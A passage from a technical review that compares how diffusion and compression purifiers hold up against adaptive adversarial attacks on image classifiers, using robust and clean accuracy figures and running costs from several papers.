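A purifier's robust accuracy can fall when somebody builds a better attack, as happened with DiffPure, the diffusion purifier that takes no vote. Its developers reported 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2022. By the end of 2023, a stronger attack had reduced the same defence to about 45%.

### How the tests handle a random purifier

Most of these tests compute the gradient of the classifier's loss back through the purifier to the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this gradient to change the image in many small steps, keeping the total change within the budget. If the computed gradient is wrong or useless, the attack fails and the defence looks stronger than it is, a problem known as gradient masking.

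An attacker who knows the defence can use two techniques to get useful gradients through it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random runs of the defence, because the gradient from one run may not help against the next. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is for purifiers whose own gradient is missing or unusable. It runs the real purifier to get the output but computes the gradient through a simpler stand-in. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Keep It Real* that the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged.

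### DiffPure's record on CIFAR-10

Nie and colleagues, who introduced DiffPure, attacked it on 512 images at 8/255. They reported accuracy under attack of 71.29% with WideResNet-70-16, a large standard classifier, and 70.64% with the smaller WideResNet-28-10. Computing an exact gradient through dozens of purification steps takes a lot of memory, so they approximated it with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim used a closer approximation in 2023 and measured an accuracy of 51.13%.

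*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) computed the gradient exactly by storing the intermediate images and recomputing one purification step at a time. It also added a second objective, which pushes each image in the reverse process away from the forward-process image at the same noise level. The attack reduced robust accuracy to 45.31% with the larger classifier and 46.88% with the smaller one. All the paper's robust accuracies for this purifier are multiples of 1/64, so the tests may have used as few as 64 images, which would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

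Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked DiffPure with much more computation but no extra objective, using 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs at each step. DiffPure averaged 45.83% over three repeats of the attack on 512 images.

| Evaluation, with WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255 | Gradient | Test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint approximation | 512 | 71.29% |
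| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Closer approximation | – | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Exact, with a second objective | Perhaps 64 | 45.31% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Exact, 20 runs per step | 512 | 45.83% |

The last two results agree closely even though the attacks differ. Li and colleagues also doubled the number of runs and then the number of steps, and got 45.64% and 46.16%, so more computation of the same kind doesn't seem to help the attacker. Their attack already needed 400,000 evaluations of the diffusion model for each image.

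Weaker attacks would have missed most of DiffPure's vulnerability. BPDA, which approximates gradients, left it with 81.40% accuracy. Chen and colleagues computed exact gradients in 2023 but still reported 53.52% accuracy, which Li and colleagues attribute to too few attack steps or too few random runs.

Using more denoising steps doesn't make purification harder to attack when the attacker computes the gradient correctly. With a deterministic sampler, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. Adding more noise, by raising the starting timestep from 100 to 150, increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

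Kang and colleagues also attacked DiffPure with an L2 budget of 0.5, which left 64.06% accuracy with the smaller classifier and 70.31% with the larger one. These results are close to the 63.0% accuracy that Carlini and colleagues certified at the same distance. The systems are different, so the figures aren't upper and lower bounds on the same quantity, but they suggest that certificates at small L2 distances don't drastically understate robustness.

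The attackers in the table don't know which random numbers the defence will draw next. An attacker who does know them succeeds more often. In the compression experiments described earlier, a similar purifier kept only 23.7% against such an attacker.

### Three scores for a random defence

With a random purifier, a classifier can label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Nie and colleagues and Kang and colleagues scored each attacked image on a single run, which Kassis, Hengartner and Yu consider statistically invalid in *DiffBreak* (2024). One run is weak evidence of how often the defence would classify that image correctly. Averaging single runs over many images still estimates the accuracy of a system that purifies each image once, but an attacker may be able to resubmit an image to such a system until it is misclassified.

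Suppose one draw gives the correct label with probability p, and the draws are independent. The defence gets ten submissions in a row right with probability p¹⁰. A majority vote moves the other way and makes the more common label more likely. With two labels, the three scores for one image would be:

| One draw correct | Vote of 11 correct | Ten tries all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 0.01% |
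| 60% | 75% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 99.97% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

At 60%, ten tries almost always produce a failure, while a vote is right three times in four.

How many tries a score should cover depends on the use. Ten is reasonable for a login system that can block a user after ten failed attempts, but a spammer can resend a message any number of times. Kassis and colleagues conclude that a defence should answer from a single purification only if errors are extremely rare on every run, and recommend a majority vote otherwise.

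The average accuracy over single draws doesn't determine the other two scores, which also depend on how the errors are spread across images. If a purifier with 48% accuracy gets the same 48% of images right on every draw, all three scores are 48%. If it gets every image right on 48% of draws, a majority vote over 11 draws is right about 45% of the time, and almost every image is misclassified at least once in ten tries.

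### DiffBreak's argument about the purifier

The usual explanation of DiffPure's robustness is that its outputs follow the distribution of natural images, in which adversarial examples are very improbable. Kassis and colleagues object that the outputs follow this distribution only if the score network points in the right direction at every noise level. The network is learned and has errors. Since each purification starts from the attacker's image, the gradient of the classifier's loss passes through every use of the network, and an attack that follows this gradient can exploit those errors.

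Their theorem states what such an attack optimises. For an image with correct label y, it changes the input x to increase

E[ probability that the classifier's label for x̂ is not y ]

where the average is over the random purified images x̂ that x can produce. The proof rewrites this as an average over whole purification paths and then takes the gradient inside the average. Kassis and colleagues describe the result as the attacker controlling the score network's weights, which they write as functions of x. In practice the weights stay fixed, and x changes only the network's outputs.

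The theorem does not specify how far an attack within a given budget can move the purified images, so it can't be used to predict robust accuracy. It also doesn't prove that the purified images are unnatural. Robust accuracy could be low because the attack leads the purifier to unnatural images, or because it leads the purifier to ordinary-looking images that the classifier gets wrong.

The theorem undermines the idea that attacks need special methods to get past the purifier. Kassis and colleagues argue that an ordinary attack with an accurate gradient already acts on the purifier, and that earlier attacks did poorly because their gradients were faulty.

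### Corrected gradients

Kassis and colleagues found several faults in earlier code, including code that its developers believed was exact. Many tests averaged over too few random runs because the software purified the copies one at a time. In other tests, rounding could make the score network run at slightly different timesteps for the output and the gradient.

The most serious omission affects guided purifiers such as GDMP, a variant of DiffPure that steers the denoising steps towards the incoming image. The attacker's input therefore influences the result at each step as well as at the start, but earlier code left the influence at each step out of the gradient. Kassis and colleagues published a module, DiffGrad, that corrects these faults and can average over up to 128 runs at a time on CIFAR-10.

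To separate the effect of better gradients from the effect of stricter scoring, they first kept the old single-draw score. With only ten optimisation steps, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.05% and GDMP's was 19.53%. All their tests used 256 images, with a margin of error of 6 points. They compare the DiffPure result with an earlier figure of 62.11%, but Kang and colleagues and Li and colleagues had already reported about 46%. The corrected gradients therefore didn't set a new low for DiffPure on this score, although they came close with a twentieth of the steps that Li and colleagues used.

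Stricter scoring made a larger difference. Purifying each final attacked image 20 times and counting any error as a failure reduced accuracy to 30.86% for DiffPure and 10.55% for GDMP with WideResNet-28-10.

### DiffBreak's results with and without a vote

The main experiments use AutoAttack with WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and two larger-image classifiers on ImageNet at 4/255. The defence purifies each image ten times on CIFAR-10 and eight times on ImageNet. In one score a single wrong label counts as a failure, while in the other the majority has to be wrong. The following table gives accuracy in percent, and its clean accuracies are for the vote:

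| Test set and classifier | Purifier | Gradient | Clean | Any draw wrong counts | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | BPDA | 91.02 | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | Corrected | 91.02 | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | BPDA | 92.19 | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | Corrected | 92.19 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
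| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | Corrected | 77.02 | 12.11 | 29.69 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | Corrected | 77.34 | 21.09 | 32.81 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | Corrected | 75.00 | 20.70 | 32.83 |

DiffPure adds noise before it purifies the image, so these experiments on DiffPure with a vote directly test the noise-and-vote defence against an attacker who knows everything about it except the next random draws. With the vote, accuracy under attack is about 39% on CIFAR-10 and 30% to 33% on ImageNet. This is 1.5 to 2.5 times the accuracy without a vote when both are measured with the corrected gradient, but far below the 72.27% that testing DiffPure with BPDA alone would have given.

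Voting scores 39%, below the single-draw record of about 46%, at least partly because of the test's stopping rule. The attack runs for up to 100 steps and ends at its first success, so the vote has to be correct at every step. If the purifier gets an image right on 70% of draws, a vote over ten draws would be correct about 95% of the time. If nothing else changed, at least one of 100 such votes would still be wrong in more than 99% of cases.

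The any-draw score is even stricter, because 100 steps of ten purifications give up to 1,000 chances to fail. A purifier that was right on 99.9% of draws would be right on all 1,000 only 37% of the time. The 17.19% figure is therefore relevant to attackers who can resubmit freely, but exaggerates the risk for a service that accepts one submission per user.

DiffHammer, an earlier attack designed for diffusion purifiers, introduced the any-draw score. The DiffHammer paper reported 36.91% for DiffPure and 31.05% for GDMP with full gradients, compared with 17.19% and 7.03% in the corrected tests. It used PGD instead of AutoAttack, so the lower figures in the corrected tests aren't due to the gradients alone.

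Kassis and colleagues also reran DiffHammer and DiffAttack with corrected gradients and concluded that these attacks' special methods add nothing. This is well supported for the majority vote, where all three attacks leave DiffPure with between 38.28% and 39.45% accuracy and DiffHammer does clearly worse on GDMP. The evidence is mixed for any-draw scoring, where DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, 7 points lower than the standard attack did. That gap is 18 of 256 images, more than chance alone would usually produce, although Kassis and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance.

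Their largest correction was to the results for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. Its developers had reported 92.67% and 92.26% accuracy under attack with the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The gradient through the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default, so the original attack had almost no gradient to use. When the attack included that gradient, majority voting over 128 purifications gave 25.78% and 27.73% accuracy.

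### Low-frequency attacks

The random noise in a diffusion purifier can mask an attack that makes unrelated changes to neighbouring pixels. Kassis and colleagues therefore adapted an image-watermark removal method that spreads smoother changes over groups of pixels. Their attack must keep the image within 0.05 of the original on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to a person, but has no L2 or L-infinity limit.

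The attack defeated the vote almost completely. On CIFAR-10, with votes over 128 copies, DiffPure had 2.73% accuracy with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one, while GDMP had 0.00% and 0.39%. On ImageNet, no combination of purifier and classifier had more than 0.39% accuracy, though the votes there used only eight copies. Adversarial training didn't help either, as DiffPure with an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had 0.78% accuracy.

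These figures can't be compared directly with those at 8/255, because this attacker may change pixel values by more than 8/255. The claim that people can't see the changes depends on an LPIPS limit taken from earlier work. If that limit is sound, the attack shows that a defence can resist attacks within a norm budget but still fail against other changes that people wouldn't notice.

A separate team has repeated the result for standard purifiers. *TARO* reports 0.0% accuracy under the low-frequency attack for both DiffPure and one-step denoising, using CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-28-10. The test averaged three trials but used only 64 images, so the true accuracy could still be as high as about 5%.

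### Training the purifier on attacks

Li and colleagues attacked DiffPure and also proposed their own defence, ADBM, which fine-tunes the diffusion model so that the reverse process starts from a noisy attacked image and ends at the clean one. An ordinary diffusion model isn't trained on attacked images, and Li and colleagues argue that its added noise doesn't hide the difference between attacked and clean images well enough. The fine-tuning uses the classifier's gradients but leaves the classifier unchanged, and it takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

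They compared several defences with WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, using their 200-step attack for the purifiers and AutoAttack for adversarial training:

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated images | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | 87.93 | 37.65 | 36.87 | 57.81 |
| GDMP | 93.16 | 22.07 | 28.71 | 35.74 |
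| Score-Opt | 91.41 | 13.28 | 10.94 | 28.91 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

Adversarial training performs far better than every purifier at the attack budget used in training. The purifiers do better against L1 and L2 attacks, which the adversarially trained classifier was not trained on. ADBM was also trained only on L-infinity attacks, but it outperforms DiffPure against the other two as well. Its average gain is 4.4 points, close to the uncertainty of about 2 points in each average, though Li and colleagues report similar gains on three other datasets. They tested ADBM with the same attack as DiffPure, but not with DiffBreak's scoring or its low-frequency changes.

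### TARO and purification by optimisation

TARO, the 2026 method mentioned earlier, optimises the image directly instead of running a reverse process. At each step it adds two different amounts of noise to the current image and denoises both versions. The version with more noise, u_c, keeps the overall structure but loses detail. The version with less noise, u_f, keeps the detail but may also keep part of the attack. The method moves the image towards

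u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

where γ controls how much detail returns. With γ = 1.5, the target lies beyond u_f.

With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *TARO* reports 88.27% robust and 93.41% clean accuracy. That robust accuracy would be far above that of adversarial training, but the attack took 20 steps and approximated the gradient through the optimisation by a single step. When AutoAttack used the gradient through the whole optimisation on 128 images, the same version had 71.09% robust accuracy. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In an earlier test, raising γ from 1.5 to 3 lowered robust accuracy from 87.04% to 55.79%.

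A second version adds a model of what adversarial perturbations look like. It kept 87.50% accuracy in the stricter test and 90.10% on the 64 images in the low-frequency test, where standard purifiers fell to zero. But this version isn't training-free, because the added model has to be trained on generated attacks.

The defence's own developers ran all these tests, and another result in the same paper is a reason to be cautious about them. CLIPure, another purifier that works by optimisation, had published robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for two versions. *TARO* reports that the original attack treated part of the optimisation as fixed, so its gradient was incomplete. With the full gradient, the robust accuracy of both versions fell to 0.0%.

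Two papers report very different robust accuracy for Score-Opt, which optimises the image with a diffusion model. *TARO* measured 74.22% for one version of it under the stricter AutoAttack test, while Li and colleagues measured 13.28% with their 200-step attack. The classifiers and possibly the versions differ, but this can hardly explain a gap of 61 points, so one of the attacks was probably much stronger. *TARO* doesn't report a result for its own method under an attack with 200 steps and exact gradients, so its lead over older purifiers remains uncertain.

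### Realistic reconstructions

Image compression can also act as a purifier, because encoding an image discards detail, which may include the attack. Some neural compression models then generate plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, so that the result looks like a natural photograph. Räber and colleagues tested whether this realism makes a purifier harder to attack. They used ImageNet, a ResNet-50, and compression models that come in a more and a less realistic version. These models are deterministic, so resubmitting an image gives the same answer and the three scores are equal.

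The Hyperprior model shows how misleading a single attack can be. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it kept 78.72% accuracy under an attack that used its own gradient. When Räber and colleagues replaced that gradient with random numbers, the attack did about equally well, so the real gradient gave the attack almost no useful information. When they used a trained substitute for the gradient, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

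For the more realistic models, the true gradient was usually the attacker's best choice, which suggests that masking isn't the main reason for their resistance. The comparison is clearest for CRDR, a model whose realism the user can set. On 5,000 images, its accuracy in percent was:

| Version and attack steps | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism, 10 steps | 46.14 | 16.24 | 8.56 | 3.84 |
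| High realism, 10 steps | 62.02 | 36.10 | 24.36 | 13.86 |
| Low realism, 400 steps | 46.14 | 7.68 | 1.52 | 0.26 |
| High realism, 400 steps | 62.02 | 19.22 | 6.46 | 1.30 |

Part of the advantage comes from higher clean accuracy, because the classifier handles realistic images better. Realism also helps preserve that accuracy under attack. After 400 steps at 4/255, the realistic version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and the other version keeps 17%.

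Realism makes attacks slower and less successful but doesn't stop them. The realistic version's accuracy at 8/255 was still falling between 200 and 400 steps, from 7.46% to 6.46%. Most of the paper's other comparisons use ten steps, and the accuracies would probably be much lower with more. These include its comparison with diffusion purifiers, in which CRDR kept 35.88% accuracy at 4/255, DiffPure 38.71% and Lee and Kim's version 42.15%.

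Under attack, the details the purifier invents change, but the picture usually still looks realistic. For these models, at least, a successful attack seems to make the purifier produce another natural-looking image that the classifier gets wrong. Compression also didn't make already robust classifiers more robust. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, accuracy fell for all of them.

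*Keep It Real* is a workshop paper, and the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the test of the defences. But they used it to correct their earlier work, which had credited compression aligned with human vision. They now attribute much of the benefit of repeated compression to gradient masking.

### Attackers who see only the answers

Purifiers do much better when the attacker has no gradients and can only query the system or transfer attacks from another model. Li and colleagues tested this on the house numbers in SVHN, with WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255. Three of their attacks use only queries. Square and RayS search for a damaging change in up to 5,000 steps, and SPSA estimates a gradient from the answers to many slightly different inputs. The fourth transfers attacks from the undefended classifier. Accuracy in percent was:

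| Defence | Clean | Square | RayS | SPSA | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.11 | 9.08 | 16.89 | 13.48 | – |
| Adversarial training with generated images | 95.56 | 67.23 | 75.16 | 80.39 | 88.57 |
| DiffPure | 93.93 | 92.15 | 92.97 | 92.19 | 91.49 |
| ADBM | 93.49 | 93.32 | 93.16 | 93.49 | 92.88 |

DiffPure loses less than 3 points under any of these attacks. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier. DiffPure's accuracy was 83.37% under SPSA and 82.81% under Square, compared with 46.88% under their own attack.

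Random answers probably explain much of the protection that a random purifier gives against query attacks. A query attack compares the answers to two similar images to decide which change to keep, and a random purifier can alter the result of that comparison each time. An attacker can average over repeated queries, much as expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients, but this multiplies the number of queries needed. A service that limits queries therefore gains more from a random purifier than one that doesn't. Voting may reduce this benefit because it makes the answers more consistent.

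The transfer test probably underestimates a careful attacker, because Li and colleagues prepared the images on a classifier with no purifier. An attacker who suspects a diffusion purifier can download one, put it in front of a substitute classifier, and prepare images against the two together. Those images should transfer better, given Fenaux and colleagues' results.

Such attacks may not carry over to a different kind of purifier. In *TARO*, low-frequency attacks prepared on DiffPure, with the same diffusion model, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0.0%. Accuracy under the same attacks was 94.7% for the version of TARO with the added attack model and 93.2% for AAOpt, the older optimisation method that TARO builds on. An attacker who sees only the system's answers would therefore have to find out, or guess, which purifier it uses.

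## Measurements of clean accuracy and running cost

Most inputs to a deployed classifier are probably not attacks, but the defence has to process all of them. It causes the classifier to mislabel some ordinary images that it would otherwise get right, and it makes classification much slower.

### Where clean accuracy is lost

The purifier can erase or change details that the classifier needs. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) compared purified ImageNet images with the originals. The score they reported for DiffPure corresponds to a typical change of about 13.5/255 per pixel value, more than three times the usual attack budget on ImageNet. Their own purifier, MAEP, an autoencoder trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones, changed values by about 4.6/255.

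Purification can change an image a lot without reducing accuracy much. DDA, a diffusion method for repairing ordinary image corruption, altered images about as much as DiffPure, but a ResNet-50 using it still had 77.92% clean accuracy, 3 points below the undefended network.

Tests on standard images may underestimate how much accuracy purification loses. Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet pictures to match the colour styles of 20 others, and the diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as MAEP. Their explanation is that classifiers usually train on pictures with randomly altered colours and diffusion models don't, so the purifier shifts unusual colours towards those in its training data.

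More votes can correct errors caused by lost detail only if the errors vary from copy to copy and the correct label is still the most common prediction. They can't restore a small feature that the purifier smooths away in every copy.

Accuracy also falls when the classifier receives noise it wasn't trained on. In the test described earlier, Zhang and colleagues added inner noise without purification. A noise-trained ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 56.8% to 32.0% with inner noise of 0.25 and to 2.2% with 0.5. These results used 10,000 outer copies per image, so more votes wouldn't have helped.

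A purifier in front of a noise-trained classifier creates the opposite mismatch, which DiffSmooth's inner noise corrects.

Abstentions are the only loss that more votes reliably reduce. Certifying any radius with a 0.1% chance of error requires the leading label to win about 66% of 100 votes, 57% of 500 or 51.6% of 10,000. Few images have a leading label whose share falls between the last two thresholds. When Zhang and colleagues cut DiffSmooth on ImageNet from 10,000 outer copies to 500, with about 20 inner copies each, its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

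### Clean accuracy with a vote

Smoothing papers report certified accuracy at radius zero, which is the share of clean images that the vote labels correctly without abstaining. Zhang and colleagues give these percentages at the best noise level:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, BEiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifier, no purifier | 75.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
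| Purifier, unmodified classifier | 79.0 | 67.4 | 82.8 |
| Purifier, noise-trained classifier | 79.8, with extra data | 48.0 | 76.2 |
| DiffSmooth, noise-trained classifier | 78.2 | 66.2 | 83.8 |

With an unmodified classifier, the purifier lowers clean accuracy no more than noise training does. Accuracy is 4 points higher with the purifier on CIFAR-10 and at most 1 point higher on ImageNet, differences that are close to or within the margin of error for 500 images. The BEiT comparison is also slightly uneven, because the unmodified version used larger images.

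The amount of noise matters much more than the choice between these defences, apart from the mismatched one. The following radius-zero percentages are for DiffSmooth with the best inner noise in each case:

| Test set and classifier | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, noise-trained | 78.2 | 70.4 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, SmoothAdv | 82.8 | 74.2 | 52.6 |
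| ImageNet, ResNet-50, noise-trained | 66.2 | 57.2 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, SmoothAdv | 66.2 | 59.0 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet, BEiT, noise-trained | 83.8 | 79.2 | 62.2 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 to obtain certificates at large radii lowers clean accuracy by 18 to 30 points. BEiT loses less than 5 points at σ = 0.5, so that level is a reasonable compromise for a large classifier.

### Clean accuracy with a purifier and no vote

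Purification papers usually purify each image once and count every answer, so their figures include no abstentions. They also tend to use less noise. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, adds 100 timesteps of noise, or σ of about 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale. For these reasons alone, the clean accuracies in purification papers should be higher than radius-zero figures.

The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of classifiers with and without purification. Each row comes from a single paper, because undefended accuracy differs between papers even for the same type of network.

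| Test set and classifier | Source | Undefended | DiffPure | The paper's own purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Chen and Lu | 94.78 | 88.62 | 92.31 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Huang and colleagues | 96.48 | 90.07 | 92.57 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | *DBLP* | 96.36 | 92.50 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Huang and colleagues | 94.73 | 86.52 | 94.14 |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP RN101 | Huang and colleagues | 78.32 | 67.58 | 71.88 |
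| CIFAR-10, CLIP RN50 | Huang and colleagues | 69.92 | 61.91 | 65.23 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | Chen and Lu | 81.66 | 61.96 | 73.67 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Huang and colleagues | 74.90 | 71.10 | 73.10 |

DiffPure lowers the clean accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 by about 6 points in both papers that tested it. The loss ranges from 4 to 11 points in the other rows except CIFAR-100, where it is nearly 20. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and images of the same size, so small details probably matter more there.

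Results for DiffPure on CIFAR-100 vary too much to show how large that loss is. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, report 45.23% clean accuracy with the same type of classifier. Chen and Lu got 81.00% when they replaced the CIFAR-100 diffusion model with one trained on CIFAR-10, although accuracy under attack fell to 40.00%. A purifier trained on the wrong dataset should reduce clean accuracy more than one trained on the right dataset, so the two papers probably used different settings or samples of test images.

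### PurSAMERE's trade-off

A defender can limit the damage to clean images by limiting how far the purifier may move them. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, measured what this costs under attack. Their purifier looks for a nearby image on which a score network predicts added noise well. It minimises

R(x) = E ‖Ξ + σ · s(x + σΞ)‖²

where Ξ is random noise with standard deviation 1 and s is the score network. The quantity σ · s should cancel Ξ if the prediction is good, so R tends to be lower near typical images. To avoid narrow dips caused by the network's own errors, the purifier checks R at a deliberately worsened point close by and moves to lower the error there. The image must stay within a set L2 distance of the input, called the purification radius.

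Hoang and colleagues tested three radii on CIFAR-10, using WideResNet-28-10 and attacks of up to 8/255. The purifier reuses fixed random numbers, and the last column gives results against an attacker who knows them.

| Purification radius | Clean | Attacker knows only the classifier | Attacker knows the whole defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
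| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

An attack of this size can have an L2 norm of up to 1.74, so a radius of 2 leaves the purifier little room to undo the attack unless it moves the image in almost exactly the right direction. A radius of 3 gives the purifier more room, but it then also moves clean images further towards typical ones.

Which radius gives the highest overall accuracy depends on how many inputs are attacks. Suppose a share a of inputs come from the attacker in the last column and the rest are clean. Overall accuracy is then

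(1 − a) · clean accuracy + a · accuracy under attack

Raising the radius from 2 to 2.5 lowers accuracy by 2.73 points on clean inputs and raises it by 15.18 on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. Raising it further to 3 helps only if more than about 33% are. These thresholds are lower if mistakes on attacked inputs do much more harm than mistakes on clean ones. Against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier, the smallest radius is best in every relevant column.

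Hoang and colleagues trained their classifier on equal parts original and purified images, using a radius of 3 for the purified ones. An existing classifier without this training would probably lose more clean accuracy. The accuracies in the last column come from an attack that approximates the purifier's gradient, and a better approximation could lower them.

Voting alone does not improve PurSAMERE, because its purifier is deterministic and gives the same output every time for the same input. Adding fresh noise before purification would allow a vote, but it would take a lot of computation. The purifier takes 232 steps, each with two gradients averaged over four noise samples, so every copy needs 1,856 passes through the score network.

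### Noise adapted to the image

Instead of limiting the purifier's movement, Huang and colleagues add less noise where the picture's main content lies. Their method splits the image into frequency bands, from broad shapes to fine texture, and measures the average strength M of each. Attacks mostly change weak, high-frequency bands, so each band gets the weight

w = 1 / (M^γ + ε₀)

where ε₀ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1.8, a band half as strong as another gets about 3.5 times the weight. The method converts these weights into a map that sets how much noise each pixel receives.

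MANI-Pure combines this with FreqPure, an earlier method. At each denoising step, FreqPure restores the strength of the low frequencies from the incoming image and keeps their positions close to the original. Huang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10 with CLIP ViT-L/14:

| Adaptive noise | FreqPure | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 86.52% |
| Yes | No | 87.30% |
| No | Yes | 91.77% |
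| Yes | Yes | 94.14% |

Adaptive noise alone corrects four more images out of 512, which could easily be chance. Most of the gain comes from FreqPure, to which adaptive noise adds a further 2.4 points. The headline claim that MANI-Pure comes within 0.59 points (three images) of the undefended classifier is its best case. With the other CIFAR-10 classifiers, the gap is 4 to 6 points. The attacks used to measure its high robust accuracies mostly ran for only ten steps.

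Adaptive noise can't replace the Gaussian noise in the certificate, because the usual proof requires the same noise distribution for every input. The certificate still holds if the defender adds Gaussian noise first, then runs MANI-Pure on each noisy copy without using the original. But Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it would strengthen the weak bands and probably leave smaller differences between bands for the adaptive step to use.

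### Preserving relationships within the image

AMRM-Pure, the method of Dou and colleagues, uses a model that hides some patches of an image and rebuilds them from the rest. To do this, the model has to work out which patches are related, for instance two similar holes in a roll of tape. Dou and colleagues found that small attacks disrupt these connections and make the reconstruction worse. Their purifier therefore changes the pixels in small steps that reduce the reconstruction error:

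x_new = x − λ · sign(∇ₓ L_rec(x))

Here L_rec is the reconstruction error and λ the step size. A limit on the total change keeps the result close to the input.

With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 88.57% when a simple masked autoencoder rebuilt the images and 92.03% with MaskDiT, a diffusion model that works on masked images. Fine-tuning MaskDiT with the classifier's loss raised this to 93.11%, but that version is no longer training-free. If the undefended classifier scores 95% to 96%, as in the papers above, the fine-tuned version loses about 2 to 3 points. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning changed clean accuracy only slightly, from 70.03% to 69.87%.

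There is only modest evidence that preserving these relationships protects clean accuracy. Changing the reconstruction model made a larger difference than fine-tuning it, and MaskDiT is simply a stronger image model.

### Purifying only suspicious inputs

A defender could avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy by purifying only inputs that look attacked, as MagNet's detector and ReACT-CLIP's correction step suggest. If a purifier lowers clean accuracy by 6 points and a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images, the loss falls to about 0.3 points, provided the flagged images are typical of clean images. The average purification time per clean image also falls by 95%.

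An attack that the detector misses reaches an undefended classifier. An attacker who knows the detector can try to evade it and fool the classifier at the same time.

Using a detector to decide when to skip purification also conflicts with the majority vote. The usual certificate doesn't hold if the detector examines the original input, just as it wouldn't if the purifier used that input. Examining each noisy copy separately preserves the certificate, but any copy that skips the purifier then reaches the classifier with all its noise, and an ordinary classifier can't classify such copies reliably.

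### What a vote of 100 costs

Zhang and colleagues timed one-shot denoising on an RTX A6000 graphics card. For 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet image, purification took 553 seconds and classification with ResNet-50 took 11 seconds, or about 55 and 1.1 milliseconds per copy. If time scales linearly with the number of copies, a majority vote over 100 copies would take about 5.6 seconds. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 10,000 copies each would take about 326 days on the same card.

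Purifying first would reduce the vote to about 0.17 seconds, but the certificate would no longer cover the input itself.

On CIFAR-10, purifying 100,000 copies took 90 seconds and the whole certification took 97 seconds, so a majority vote over 100 copies would take about a tenth of a second. DiffSmooth's 21 inner copies raised the total to 240 seconds, with classification taking longer than purification. On ImageNet, the inner copies raised the total by a much smaller proportion, from 564 to 776 seconds.

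Dou and colleagues timed DiffPure and their own method on an A40 GPU, using batches of 32 images. The next table converts all these times into seconds for a vote over 100 copies, assuming the defender processes them in similar batches. The one-shot row includes only purification time.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot diffusion denoising | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| DiffPure | 39 | 255 |
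| AMRM-Pure, masked autoencoder | 57 | 98 |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | 103 | 248 |

DiffPure takes roughly 45 or more times as long as one-shot denoising, and the difference in graphics cards is too small to explain this. The most accurate training-free version of AMRM-Pure takes almost as long as DiffPure on ImageNet and more than twice as long on CIFAR-10.

### Faster purifiers

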